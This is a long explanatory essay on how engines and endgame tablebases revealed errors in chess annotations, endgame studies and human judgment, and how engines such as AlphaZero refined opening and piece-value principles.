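Jean-Marc Alliot, a computer scientist in Toulouse, used a much stronger evaluator, Stockfish. According to CNRS News' *How Should Chess Players Be Rated?* (2017), its analysis of more than two million positions from 26,000 games by the world champions took 62,000 hours of computing time. Alliot estimated how likely each champion was to make a mistake in a given situation and used this to predict how any two of them would score against each other. For champions who had actually played each other, his predictions were better than those based on Elo ratings.

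*Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) lists predicted results between champions in their best years, with Magnus Carlsen scoring 54% against Fischer and 57% against Vasily Smyslov. Readers objected that modern players memorise long openings with an engine's help, and some refused to believe that Alexander Khalifman would have had a slight edge over Karpov. They also questioned the assumption that Stockfish's moves were almost perfect. Their doubt was reasonable, since Stockfish lost its match to AlphaZero later that year. Alliot himself said that the method still needed many checks.

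### Why nobody can average these figures

A single move can count as an error in one of these studies and not in another. Suppose a player's move lowers the engine's score from +0.30 to −0.40, but the position remains a draw. A tablebase would show no error. Kingston could have listed the move, because he ignored only differences of about half a pawn. Guid and Bratko would have added 0.70 to the player's total loss but not counted a blunder. Regan and Haworth would have recorded only that the move didn't match the engine's first choice. Conversely, in a difficult endgame, a move that throws away a win may barely change the score.

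The samples differ as much as the thresholds. Some consist of endgame studies, which are harder to get right than ordinary endings, and others of title matches, which bring together the best players of their time under unusual pressure. Even the same players' error rate varies with the position. Regan and colleagues found that the average error was almost twice as large when a player was about half a pawn ahead as when the position was level.

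For these reasons, a percentage is only useful together with the question it answers:

| Question | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| How many published endgame studies are faulty? | At least 6.7% of those the six-piece tables could test (2,665 of 40,056) |
| How often do players change the result once six pieces are left? | At least once in about 12% of the games that get that far |
| How reliable are Alekhine's notes to New York 1924? | Serious errors in about one game in seven, according to Rybka 3 |
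| How often did champions blunder in title matches? | In roughly 1% to 5% of moves, if Crafty's scores are right and a blunder costs more than a pawn |
| How often are masters' annotations wrong in general? | No figure |

There is no figure for basic endgame positions either, only Müller and Haworth's judgment that reversals are very rare. Kingston's check suggests that most games in an annotated classic like Alekhine's book contain something to correct, though any particular note is probably right.

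## Could the errors have been found without engines?

About half of the faults that the tablebases found in endgame studies were already known. In the 2010 check, van der Heijden and colleagues found previously unreported faults in 545 of the 1,349 faulty draw studies and 662 of the 1,316 faulty win studies. The faults in the other 1,458 studies, 55% of the total, had already been reported.

The 55% figure is the only measured answer to the question, and it doesn't separate faults found by people from those found by computers. By 2010 chess programs had been getting stronger for two decades, and even moderate players could use them to find faults. Some enthusiasts systematically checked the prizewinning studies of famous composers, and others loaded tablebases onto their hard disks. The articles don't report how many of the 1,458 known faults were found this way, so people working without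 computers may have found far fewer than 55%.

On the other hand, people could have found more than they did, because some of the new faults are very short. In 1940 E. Prevorovsky shared second and third prize in a tournament for composers with this position, in which White is supposed to draw:

- White: king a3, rook h6, knight h5, pawn c6
- Black: king b1, bishop h2, pawn d2

The solution begins 1.c7 Bxc7 2.Ng3, and Prevorovsky expected Black to take the knight. Black can instead promote with 2...d1=Q. Then 3.Rh1 pins the new queen to the king, but 3...Bd6 is checkmate. In a 1986 study by the grandmaster composer Nadareishvili, White checks with the rook, and Black's king is supposed to go toward squares where taking the rook gives stalemate, but it can go the other way.

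Van der Heijden and colleagues chose examples for their appeal, so the examples don't show how many of the 1,207 new faults were this easy to find. Some were much harder. In 2002, the grandmaster John Nunn pointed out that White had a second way to win on move 4 of a 1952 study. But van der Heijden and colleagues found a larger flaw on move 1, where Black can draw by moving the king to b6 instead of b5. This deliberately loses a move, so the same position arises with White to move instead of Black, and White can no longer win.

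### Where the mistakes tended to be

Some kinds of mistake recurred in annotated games, and a reader who knew them could have guessed where to look. Kingston noticed several in Alekhine's *My Best Games of Chess*.

Some errors came from annotating by result, which means praising the winner's moves and faulting the loser's because of how the game ended. Alekhine beat Torres in Seville in 1922 with a queen sacrifice on move 28, and his notes give the impression that Torres, who had White, was already lost by move 24. But when a black pawn attacked his bishop on e3 on move 26, Torres could still have held the game by retreating the bishop to g1. His position became lost only when he took the pawn instead.

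Alekhine also overlooked defences when he was attacking, especially perpetual checks. In a note to his 1914 game against Siegbert Tarrasch, he planned to sacrifice a knight on h6 and then put a rook on e6, where a pawn could take it. Tarrasch could have answered with a knight check on g4. Alekhine would have had to capture the knight, Tarrasch would have taken the rook, and Alekhine would have had nothing better than a draw by perpetual check. Alekhine was right that he was winning in that position, but the winning line began with a quiet pawn move.

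Long variations tended to go wrong near the end. Against George Thomas in 1923, Alekhine spent more than half an hour at the board on the reply 33...Qc3. His published line against it runs to 41.Bd5 Ne7, but Black's last move is a serious blunder, and 41...Rc2+ saves the game. White could have won earlier in the line with another quiet pawn move, 35.h3. Longer lines give an annotator more chances to make a mistake. If an annotator picks the right move 97% of the time, a 17-ply line like this one has only a 60% chance of containing no mistake.

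Most of Alekhine's errors were in his notes rather than his moves, as in his 1925 game against Richard Réti. Alekhine offered a rook with 26...Re3. Kingston checked and confirmed every move Alekhine played after Réti's reply, but Alekhine's notes on two other replies contain serious mistakes. In one, he wrote that a rook capture loses at once for White, but White wins at the end of the line he gave. Comparing his moves with his notes is a little unfair, though, because he chose these games for the quality of his moves.

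Alekhine also had a motive to make his play look better than it was, because until 1927 he was looking for backers for a match against Capablanca. Kingston suggests that his notes were partly sales pitches. In a 1923 match game against Muffang, Alekhine claimed that at move 29 White could no longer save the game. His own analysis of the best defence ends with a black rook attacking White's bishop on f4. He considered only two replies, a bishop retreat to g3 and a queen move, and both lose. White draws with 34.Bxh6, which takes a pawn, or 34.Be3. Kingston finds some of the oversights in this part of the book fairly obvious, and wonders whether Alekhine was in a hurry or too eager to suggest that he had been winning all along.

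The motive is a guess, and Kingston notes that it doesn't explain the missed perpetual checks, which come mostly from games after 1927. He calls annotation by result and the overlooked defences minor patterns, and lists eight games for the first and ten for the second, out of more than 200 in the book. A reader who looked only for these patterns would have missed most of the errors.

### Checking notes against each other

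A reader can catch some errors without analysing any moves. The chess historian Edward Winter argues that an annotator's marks "should tell a coherent story of mistakes and their exploitation". He criticised Reuben Fine's book on the 1972 world championship match for failing this test. In the fifth and sixth games, Fine accused Spassky of a string of bad moves, yet Spassky still had a draw available many moves later.

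The test follows from the definition of a true value. A player who has thrown away a draw can get it back only if the opponent also makes a mistake. Suppose a book says that Spassky was lost by move 20 but could have drawn on move 35. Then Fischer must have gone wrong in between, and the notes should show where. If they don't, at least one of the claims is false, but the reader can't tell which. The notes may not contradict each other if the annotator never meant the question marks that strictly. The Australian champion Cecil Purdy feared that students get wrong impressions because writers condemn errors that are "really extremely slight".

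Comparing two games in the same book can reveal a contradiction just as easily. Pablo Morán's book on Alekhine's last years contains a 1944 game in which Alekhine, playing White, pushed a pawn to d4 on move 7 and won. The book gives the move an exclamation mark. Sixteen pages later the same position occurs with Alekhine playing Black, and the book criticises 7.d4 and recommends 7.a4. Winter uses this to illustrate annotation by result. The contradiction remained in the 1989 English edition.

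In his book on the Nottingham tournament of 1936, Alekhine commented on the same opening position twice and contradicted himself about whether 5.d3 or 5.e3 was better. A reader named T.V. Parrott pointed this out in the magazine *CHESS* in 1953, and Arthur Oliver did so in an Australian magazine in 1962. Winter later asked the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who replied that the two moves are equally good according to modern theory.

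These checks only work if the notes contradict each other. Comparing books would not have exposed Kling and Horwitz's error, because later authors all agreed with them.

### What people found with a board

Before computers, the field of endgame studies relied on "cook hunters" and strong analysts such as André Chéron to find flaws in published compositions. Roycroft asked in a chapter title in his 1972 book whether the cook hunter was a friend or a "fiend with microscope". Computers made the work easier but also produced false alarms. ChessBase's *Many cooks spoil the study* explains that engines used to misjudge fortresses that people could often recognize as draws, and that a person still has to check each reported flaw.

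Readers of game collections found errors as well. In 1950 A.C. Simonson wrote to *CHESS* that Harry Golombek's book on Capablanca contained hundreds of errors in its printing, diagrams and notes. Golombek answered that the English edition had only one misprint and blamed the American publisher for the rest. The editor replied that Simonson's criticisms of the analysis applied to the English edition too and seemed well founded. He added that the criticisms of the first few games alone would fill a page of the magazine.

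Other corrections came from rival analysts. Alekhine published a game with five queens on the board, which he said he had played in Moscow in 1915, but historians now know that he invented it. He was especially proud of a quiet rook move near the end. In 1985 the Dutch master Tim Krabbé showed that Black can answer it with a bishop check and probably draw, and analysis with Rybka later supported his conclusion. In 1997, six years before Kasparov's book, Robert Hübner rejected Alekhine's reason for leaving a pawn alone in Mieses–Alekhine. Hübner was exceptionally thorough, and one of Winter's correspondents suggested that his notes to his 1981 loss against Lajos Portisch were the longest anyone had written about a single game. But good chess programs were available by the time he gave his verdict on Mieses–Alekhine, so he may not have reached it unaided.

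The clearest account of what one person could do comes from Gserper, a grandmaster who attended the school run by Botvinnik and Kasparov. In *How To Learn From Chess Masters' Mistakes*, he says Kasparov wanted him to improve his play in complicated positions and told him to find as many errors as possible in one of Kasparov's own annotated games. The game, against Viktor Korchnoi, was in *The Test of Time*, a book that Winter had praised as fully worthy of a world champion. Gserper spent almost a month on this one game, filled a notebook of about 50 pages and found eight major mistakes. He later lost the notebook, so nobody can check his findings with an engine. If he remembers correctly, a talented young player could find serious errors in the notes of one of the best players in the world, though the work was slow.

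### Skill, time and difficulty

Someone with only a month to check notes could choose them by the strength of the annotator, checking the weaker ones, or by the position being annotated. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) provides some evidence that the position is a better guide to where errors occur than the player is.

Researchers took about 200 million games from a free internet server for amateurs and about a million tournament games by top players, and kept every position with six or fewer pieces. They left out lost positions, because a player who is already losing can't make the result worse. They then used a tablebase to check the remaining 24.6 million amateur moves and 880,000 master moves, and counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result.

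Their simplest measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they call the blunder potential, β. If a position has 20 legal moves and 18 of them spoil the result, β is 0.9, and a player who moved at random would blunder 90% of the time. Real players do better. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. Then

chance of a blunder = β / (c − (c − 1) × β).

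The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the masters, which gives these approximate rates:

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs blunder | Masters blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

Masters are far more accurate than amateurs in the same kind of position, but masters in dangerous positions blunder more often than amateurs in safe ones. In actual games, players rated 2700 blundered more often when 90% of the available moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

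Anderson and colleagues then tested how well a computer could predict blunders from each kind of information. They used amateur games in which each player had three minutes, and selected equal numbers of blunders and sound moves, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| Ratings of the two players | 55% |
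| Time left on the player's clock | 53% |
| All three | 75% |

Difficulty was by far the best predictor of blunders, and adding ratings and time didn't improve the predictions. Among the masters, difficulty alone was right 77% of the time. Skill still matters. When Anderson and colleagues compared players in the same position, ratings predicted blunders correctly 62% of the time. But they also found a few common positions in which stronger amateurs made more errors than weaker ones, even though the player had a forced win.

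A reader in 1930 had no tablebase and couldn't have calculated the blunder potential, but people can judge danger fairly well by eye. In an online quiz, 720 visitors from chess forums looked at pairs of positions and guessed which one White had blundered in. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the computer model.

These results come from moves played in simplified positions, many of them in seconds, so they may not apply to annotators' notes. If they do, a sceptical reader should have first checked the notes on positions in which most moves lose, regardless of the annotator.

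### From an afternoon to beyond human search

The corrected verdicts differ enormously in how much work it took, or would have taken, to find the mistake:

| Work required | Examples |
|---|---|
| An afternoon or less with a board | The supposed perpetual check in Spielmann–Alekhine; the trapped bishop in the notes to Yates–Alekhine; Prevorovsky's study |
| Years of dispute among strong analysts | Fischer's claim that 51...Kd4 wins against Botvinnik; Alekhine's reason for rejecting 22.Qxb7 in Mieses–Alekhine; Chéron's verdict on rook and pawn against bishop and pawn |
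| More than people could search | The win with two bishops against a knight; the longest wins in the eight-piece tables |

Nobody has counted how many errors belong in each row, and some disputes belong in more than one. For example, people worked out without engines that 51...Kd4 only draws, but it took engines to prove that Fischer had missed a win on move 44.

The last row contains errors that even the most diligent analyst would not have found. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes a win that takes 273 perfect moves. White's king goes behind the pawns to h6 and then down to f2. After 129 moves it still has to go back the way it came and over to the queenside, where threats of mate finally win Black's bishop. An analyst who called this position a draw could not realistically have discovered the mistake.

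Even so, a reader could sometimes have seen that a verdict had little support. Kling and Horwitz gave no support for their claim, and readers had reason to doubt it by 1972 at the latest, when Roycroft drove the knight out of its corner.

### Why simple errors survived

The errors in the first row need a different explanation, because any competent player could have found them. Many readers assumed that a master had seen more than they had. In 1986 *CHESS* advised readers to stop and investigate any move they found hard to understand, but assured them: "It will not be an error: this analysis is of top quality."

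Critics who weren't masters met resistance. In 1940 a reviewer in the same magazine scolded the American writer Fred Reinfeld for accusing Tarrasch of "gross blunders" and Euwe of miscalculating, because Reinfeld's playing record was much weaker than theirs. That record had no bearing on whether his criticisms were correct. More fairly, the reviewer also pointed out that Reinfeld's writings contained gross errors too, and that he had seldom done the analysis behind his criticisms himself.

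Readers were sensible to defer to Alekhine on any single note, because most of his judgments were right and an amateur who disagreed with one was probably wrong. But when thousands of readers reasoned this way, nobody checked the notes that were wrong.

Copying made mistakes look better supported than they were. Philip Sergeant, who published a collection of Morphy's games in 1916, complained that so many analysts borrowed without acknowledgement that he often couldn't trace a note's source. Five books that agree may therefore contain only one person's analysis. In June 1985 Raymond Keene criticised Hübner's 14th move in a game against Kasparov and asked why he hadn't pushed a pawn to a5. *CHESS* criticised the same move a month later, apparently relying on Keene's column. Kasparov then published his own notes, in which he called the move an excellent idea and rejected the pawn push with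 a two-move line. He identified Hübner's fatal errors as moves 27 and 30, which neither publication had mentioned. According to Winter, neither publication printed a correction.

Checking also took a lot of time. Imre König, who annotated a 1946 tournament, thought that a conscientious annotator had to study a game at least as much as the players had. John Nunn said that annotators didn't always have the time for this. Some spent much less. Leonard Barden, an English player and journalist, saw Savielly Tartakower writing down variations during at least one of his own games, and Tartakower is one of the annotators Kingston ranks as less accurate. A reader might spend weeks checking the analysis properly and get no more than a letter published in a magazine.

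Errors in published openings had a better chance of being caught, because somebody might play the moves. Gserper thinks that the master Endre Steiner was following a note in Alekhine's New York book when he tried to get a quick draw against Capablanca, who refuted the idea. Most variations in notes are never tested in a game.

Annotators seem to have been more careful where many strong readers checked their work. Purdy wrote in 1938 that ordinary bad annotation wouldn't pass in Russia, because "there are thousands who can pull bad notes to pieces". He considered Botvinnik the most searching annotator in the world, and seventy years later Kingston found Botvinnik and Fischer the most accurate of the annotators he checked.

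## Did engines also change the general principles of play?

Chess books also teach rules of thumb, such as "a queen is worth nine pawns", which readers can apply to positions that no book covers. Engines changed expert judgments of many openings and types of position, but most of the general rules still hold, with more exceptions than before.

As with the lesson about rooks on the seventh row, a single counterexample can't refute such a rule. Someone has to show that the recommended choice does worse on average in the positions it is meant for. Suppose a rule picks the better move in 80% of positions. A player who can't recognise the other 20% should follow it every time, but an engine that can recognise them should break it there. So an engine's win after breaking a rule doesn't show that people should stop teaching the rule. Few researchers have compared average results in this way, and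 most of the evidence comes from engine games, statistics and the impressions of strong players.

### What the pieces are worth

Beginners learn that a knight or a bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) traces these values to the eighteenth-century Modenese school. Later authors made small changes. The computing pioneer Alan Turing valued a bishop at 3.5 pawns and Fischer at 3.25, and estimates for the queen ranged from 9 to 10.

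*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) derived values from 10,000 positions in games that AlphaZero had played against itself. The researchers counted how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side had, and fitted the formula

predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁ × extra pawns + w₂ × extra knights + …),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the value of a piece in pawns.

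| Source | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modenese school, eighteenth century | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Larry Kaufman, grandmaster, 1999 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero's games, 2020 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Kaufman, 2022, with queens on the board | 3.25 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.75 |

AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game, produced nearly the same piece values that beginners already learned. The researchers warn against treating their figures as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games were longer and less varied than human games. The values also depend on the rules. When the researchers let pawns move sideways, a knight was worth only 1.8 pawns.

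The small differences can matter in an exchange. A queen is worth one pawn more than a rook and a bishop together by the traditional count, but about half a pawn more by the values estimated from AlphaZero's games. In *The AI Revolution in Chess*, Doknjas analyses two games with this imbalance and writes that engines without neural networks tended to overestimate the queen.

Fixed values are much less useful for judging a single position. Tang and colleagues define a piece's value in a position as the change in Stockfish's score when they remove it from the board. They trained networks to predict this value for about 12 million pieces from grandmaster games. Networks given only a piece's type and square were off by 0.78 pawns on average, and a network given the whole board was still off by 0.65. In one comparison, Black had a bishop on g7 in two different positions. The whole-board network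 estimated its value at 4.5 pawns where it was stuck behind White's pawns and 9.5 where it was taking part in an attack.

Good players always knew that an active bishop was worth more than a passive one. The traditional piece values were averages, and the engines' averages are close to them.

### Giving up material for activity

The values imply that a player shouldn't give up material without getting something for it. Human players had long given up material in return for more active pieces, as Alekhine did when he gave up his queen against Mieses in 1913. The engines of the early 2000s, however, generally sacrificed only when they could calculate a concrete gain. AlphaZero and its successors often gave up material without such a gain, and Sadler and Giddins describe these sacrifices as long-term investments.

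Alexander Grischuk's win against Hikaru Nakamura in Moscow in 2019 shows the disagreement between the two generations of engines. Nakamura took a pawn in the Catalan, an opening in which White puts a bishop on g2. After Black's 21st move the position was:

- White: king g1, queen c2, rooks c1 and d1, bishop e4, knights d4 and e3, pawns a4, b2, e2, f2, g3 and h2
- Black: king g8, queen h5, rooks a8 and c8, bishops a6 and e7, knight b8, pawns a5, b4, c6, e6, f7, g7 and h7

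White is a pawn down and has no immediate way to break through. Older engines rated Black's position as satisfactory because of the extra pawn, but newer ones rated the position as much better for White. Grischuk played his king to g2, advanced his h- and f-pawns, and gradually took squares away from Black's queen until he won.

The result alone doesn't settle the argument, since Nakamura could have reached a satisfactory position with 25...c5. Two engine games from 2019 are better evidence. Leela Chess Zero played White in the same opening against an older version of Stockfish and got an overwhelming position both times. Grandmasters now prepare such sacrifices in advance. Doknjas mentions Daniil Dubov, one of Carlsen's assistants for the 2018 world championship match, who has introduced several in the Catalan and related openings.

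A sacrifice that keeps winning may still be unsound if the opponents defend badly. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network that chooses moves without searching ahead and often sacrifices material for long-term gains. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess but only about 2299 against other engines, which were better at finding tactical refutations. Part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of opponents.

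Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, described the same thing happening during AlphaZero's training. An early version underestimated a later version's long-term sacrifices and lost. An even later version accepted some of those sacrifices, defended well and won with its extra material. Training improved AlphaZero's judgment of when to make a sacrifice and when to accept one.

### The march of the rook's pawn

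Manuals recommended occupying the centre and treated early pawn moves at the edge of the board as slow and potentially weakening. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a study of how engines changed professional chess, reports that AlphaZero and Leela did well by pushing edge pawns and that grandmasters adopted the idea almost immediately.

The usual plan is to push the h-pawn to h4, h5 and perhaps h6. If Black has castled and has a pawn on g6, White can exchange pawns there and open the h-file for a rook. If the pawn gets to h6 instead, it takes g7 away from Black's king and can allow mating threats much later in the game.

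In *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, Doknjas (2022) writes that the march is "not at all new", but that newer engines value it much more highly than older ones did. It works especially well against the Grünfeld, an opening in which Black puts a bishop on g7, and one such line became much more popular from 2019 onward. In *A model Grunfeld for White*, Sadler calls the march a well-known theme in modern human chess and says that Carlsen has used it often in Grünfeld positions. Carlsen named AlphaZero as an inspiration for his play in 2019.

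Engines don't push the h-pawn in every position. Sadler and Giddins found a contrast in the sixth Botvinnik–Tal game of 1960. While Black's king's rook was still on f8, the engines favored a quick attack with the f-pawn. Once Tal had moved that rook to c8, where it no longer supported the f-pawn, they first advanced the h-pawn to loosen the pawns around White's king. The engine games with these h-pawn moves were drawn, so the advance helped Black cope with a misplaced rook but didn't give him an advantage.

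### Openings that rose and fell

The Ruy Lopez begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. Black's traditional reply is 3...a6. For a long time players considered the Berlin Defence, 3...Nf6, slightly worse. In its best-known line the players exchange queens by move eight, and Black's king has to recapture on d8, so Black can no longer castle.

Kramnik recalls that the engines of the 1990s gave White an advantage of about +1 in the Berlin endgame. He thought Black's only real problems were the lost right to castle and the difficulty of connecting the rooks, and he trusted his own judgment. He used the Berlin successfully in his 2000 match against Kasparov, and it is now a standard way for top players to equalise with Black. Modern engines evaluate most of the resulting positions as equal, which supports his judgment over the earlier engines' evaluation.

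AlphaZero doesn't show that the Berlin (3...Nf6) is better than the traditional 3...a6. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) compared four training runs that began from different random settings. After a million training steps, two of the networks gave 3...Nf6 a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave 3...a6 a probability nearly as high. The researchers see no major theoretical difference between the moves. Someone who had trained AlphaZero only once might have concluded that one move was clearly superior.

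Assessments of the Catalan line that Nakamura played changed more than once. Older engines recommended his move, 9...c6, but newer ones rated it dubious. In the same year, Carlsen beat Ding Liren with 9...Nd5. In that line Black gives up a pawn for quick development, so Black rather than White has the initiative. Doknjas says 9...Nd5 arguably revived the whole line, but he calls Boris Gelfand's later reply, 17.h4, an extremely critical test of it.

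In the King's Indian, an opening in which Black also puts a bishop on g7, White's position improved. Botvinnik closed the centre against Tal with 10.d5. The alternative, 10.c5, was known but had little reputation until Artur Yusupov used it against Kasparov in 1990. Yusupov got the better of the opening but lost the game. In the line that modern engines favour, White gives up a pawn to damage Black's pawn structure and then tries to shut in the bishop on g7. Leela beat a version of Stockfish this way in 2020.

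Such examples are easier to find than reliable rankings of openings. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) tested ten first moves for White and ten replies to 1.e4 at three levels of engine strength, with 290 games for each opening at each level. The top-scoring opening changed from level to level, but the researchers found no statistically reliable evidence that an opening's value depended on strength. A score from 290 games can be off by almost six percentage points by chance, so openings of similar quality can easily switch ranks.

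### What AlphaZero rediscovered

McGrath and colleagues also looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero's network, which couldn't have copied them from people because it had learned only by playing itself.

Each layer of a neural network represents a position as a long list of numbers. For each concept, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to predict the concept's value, such as Stockfish 8's score for king safety. They fitted the sums on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of training, and compared the results with predictions made directly from the board.

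The researchers measured accuracy with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For predictions of Stockfish 8's overall score, r² was very low early in training and exceeded 0.75 in the middle of the network after 64,000 steps. A separate analysis tested how well material, king safety and other concepts predicted AlphaZero's own evaluation. Before seeing any of these measurements, Kramnik judged samples of 100 games between successive versions of AlphaZero.

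| Training steps | What had developed |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | A crude sense of material, which begins to predict AlphaZero's evaluation |
| 32,000 | A solid grasp of material; king safety, threats and mobility also begin to predict the evaluation |
| 25,000–60,000 | Familiar opening moves quickly replace nearly random ones |
| 64,000 | Better judgment of attacks and king safety, according to Kramnik |
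| 128,000 | Piece values close to the accepted ones; better judgment of which attacks will succeed |

AlphaZero therefore learned about material first, as beginners do. Kramnik also thought that it learned tactics before positional play, but matches between versions only weakly supported this. The 64,000-step version was 365 Elo points stronger than the 32,000-step version in tactical openings and 343 points stronger in positional ones.

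AlphaZero's opening choices narrowed during training, whereas those of human players broadened over time. Almost all recorded games from before 1800 begin with 1.e4, and players later tried more alternatives. AlphaZero started by giving all 20 first moves the same probability and then discarded most of them. By the end, its choices were about as varied as an even choice among seven or eight moves, though training deliberately added some randomness.

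These results show that AlphaZero's network contained information about many things that human teachers consider important, but not that AlphaZero followed the teachers' advice about them. Information about how safe a king is doesn't determine how much material an attack on it is worth. A successful prediction also doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, since the network may use something else that usually occurs with that concept.

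A failed prediction is just as hard to interpret. Manuals warn players not to put their pawns on squares of the same colour as their own bishop, because the pawns block it. The number of such pawns was one of the concepts the researchers could not predict well from the network. AlphaZero may have made little use of this number, but the method favoured sums with few terms, which may have made concepts involving many pawns harder to predict.

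The researchers could only look for concepts they had defined beforehand, most of them taken from Stockfish or other established chess knowledge. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later found features in AlphaZero's games that were absent from human games. AlphaZero rediscovered much of the old teaching, but nobody has measured how much of its knowledge that teaching covers.

### Refuted or refined?

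Sadler and Giddins believe that the new engines have refuted "a great many shibboleths" about which positions are good or bad. Sadler and Regan had been more cautious in *Game Changer* (2019). They wrote that much of AlphaZero's play matched the accepted wisdom of the past 200 years, and they put "rules" and "broken" in quotation marks when describing the exceptions.

The two views are compatible because Sadler and Giddins are talking about types of position. The Catalan and King's Indian examples support their view, since the new verdicts held up in games between very strong engines. But a player can accept both verdicts and still believe that extra pawns are valuable and a damaged pawn structure is a weakness. White got enough in return for a pawn in both openings, which changes how a player should weigh these factors in such positions.

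A fairer test of whether engines changed a principle is whether the advice for an ordinary case has changed. It is too easy to say that they merely refined the principles, because any rule can survive with enough exceptions. By this test, the principle of piece values has not changed. Players should still keep their material unless they see good compensation, though they should now accept less tangible forms of it. The Berlin added an exception to the advice to castle, since losing the right to castle matters less once the queens are gone.

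The old advice that an early advance of the rook's pawn is usually too slow held up worst. It is no longer a good summary when Black has a bishop on g7, where an early h4 is now one of the first moves a grandmaster considers. The advice may still be sound in other positions, where nobody has compared the results systematically.

### Changes in human play

Grandmasters' adoption of an idea is only moderate evidence that it is good. Stanford's *Study reveals how cultural factors influence chess move choice* describes a study of master games from 1971 to 2019, which found that players of the Najdorf Sicilian copied moves that top players had used in famous games. In another opening, the Caro-Kann, players copied moves from won games more often than chance would predict.

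Several studies nevertheless suggest that engines changed how people play. *Diversifying AI* (2023) cites research by González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta showing that professionals changed their style after the publication of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) reports that top players' moves now lose less value, as measured by an engine, than they used to. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a concern that players are becoming more alike because they all prepare the same engine-approved moves.

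Some evidence suggests that elite players have recently moved away from engine play. Anicker cites a 2024 study by Bilalić and colleagues which found that elite players had become less precise in the preceding few years. He suspects that they leave the best-known engine lines to confuse opponents who have memorised them. The masters who reviewed the games in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* also said that professionals now look for slightly inferior opening moves that pose difficult problems.

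The largest recent study, *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026), covers 3.9 million classical tournament games from 2015 to 2023, played by people of a much wider range of strengths. The share of draws rose from about 24% before the pandemic to 28% after it, while ratings hardly changed. The increase was about as large when the same two players met again with the same colours.

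Stronger players draw more often, so the rise in draws could mean that nearly everyone had improved. Ratings wouldn't show this, because they measure players only against each other. Players rated 2000 after the pandemic drew about as often as players rated 2144 before it, and players rated 1700 drew about as often as earlier players rated 1906.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove think the most likely cause is Stockfish's switch to a neural network in September 2020, but the pandemic interrupted tournaments at the same time. Their data also contain only results, so the researchers cannot tell whether players drew more games because they had memorised better openings, defended more accurately or learned new principles.

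## How often are engines themselves wrong, and how is it found out?

Later engines and tables have overturned engine verdicts as well as human ones. Computers refuted many endgame studies, but newer programs have found flaws in some of the refutations, so those studies appear to be correct after all. Van der Heijden and colleagues mention this but don't say how often it happened.

Verdicts on games change too. *Speelman's Agony #63* (Speelman, 2017) describes a very complicated ending from that year's European Club Cup. Speelman, a grandmaster, first believed his engine, which showed Black winning. When he let it run longer, it showed that White could hold. He also recalls the 2004 world championship match, where Vladimir Kramnik's team correctly predicted an opening line against Peter Leko but assessed it completely wrongly.

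Nobody can give a general error rate for engines, because nobody knows the true value of most positions. Researchers can measure errors only where an endgame tablebase gives the correct result, or where an engine's evaluations are inconsistent with each other.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov played White against anyone who wanted to vote online. MSN, Microsoft's web portal, hosted the game, published advice from several analysts and held a vote on each of Black's moves. Volunteers analysed the game together on bulletin boards, using engines and endgame tables that covered positions with up to five pieces.

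The game came down to a queen ending in which both sides were trying to promote a pawn. On move 58 the World voted for 58...Qe4, which analysts already knew to be losing. Irina Krush, one of MSN's analysts, had worked out a much tougher defence with 58...Qf5, but MSN never posted her analysis. Kasparov and Boris Alterman claimed that this move lost as well. Regan, in *Proving the Draw^H^H^H^H Win After 58...Qf5*, set out to show that it drew. (Each "^H" is the code for a backspace, and he added them to the title later.)

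The main line leads to this position after 65...Qg1+:

- White: king g5, queen f4, pawn g6
- Black: king a2, queen g1, pawn d5

Kasparov and Alterman continued 66.Kf6 Qb6+ 67.Kf7 Qb7+ 68.Kg8. Regan found that Black could then reach a position it could defend. He also had answers to White's other plans and concluded that the ending was a draw.

In November Peter Karrer finished computing a table for this ending, with White's pawn on g6 or g7 and Black's on the d-file. It showed that White wins with 68.Ke6. If Black plays 68...d4, White checks on f2 and g1 and then plays g7, with the queen behind the pawn. White can also win with 67.Kg7. Regan had considered that move but overlooked a queen check on h2.

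Kasparov and Alterman were therefore right that White could win, but their 68.Kg8 lets Black draw. Regan was right that their line only draws, and the table confirmed his analysis of the position it leads to. But he wrongly inferred that the whole ending was a draw, because White had a better move than 68.Kg8. In the line he gives from the table, White captures Black's last pawn on move 84, 37 plies after the position above.

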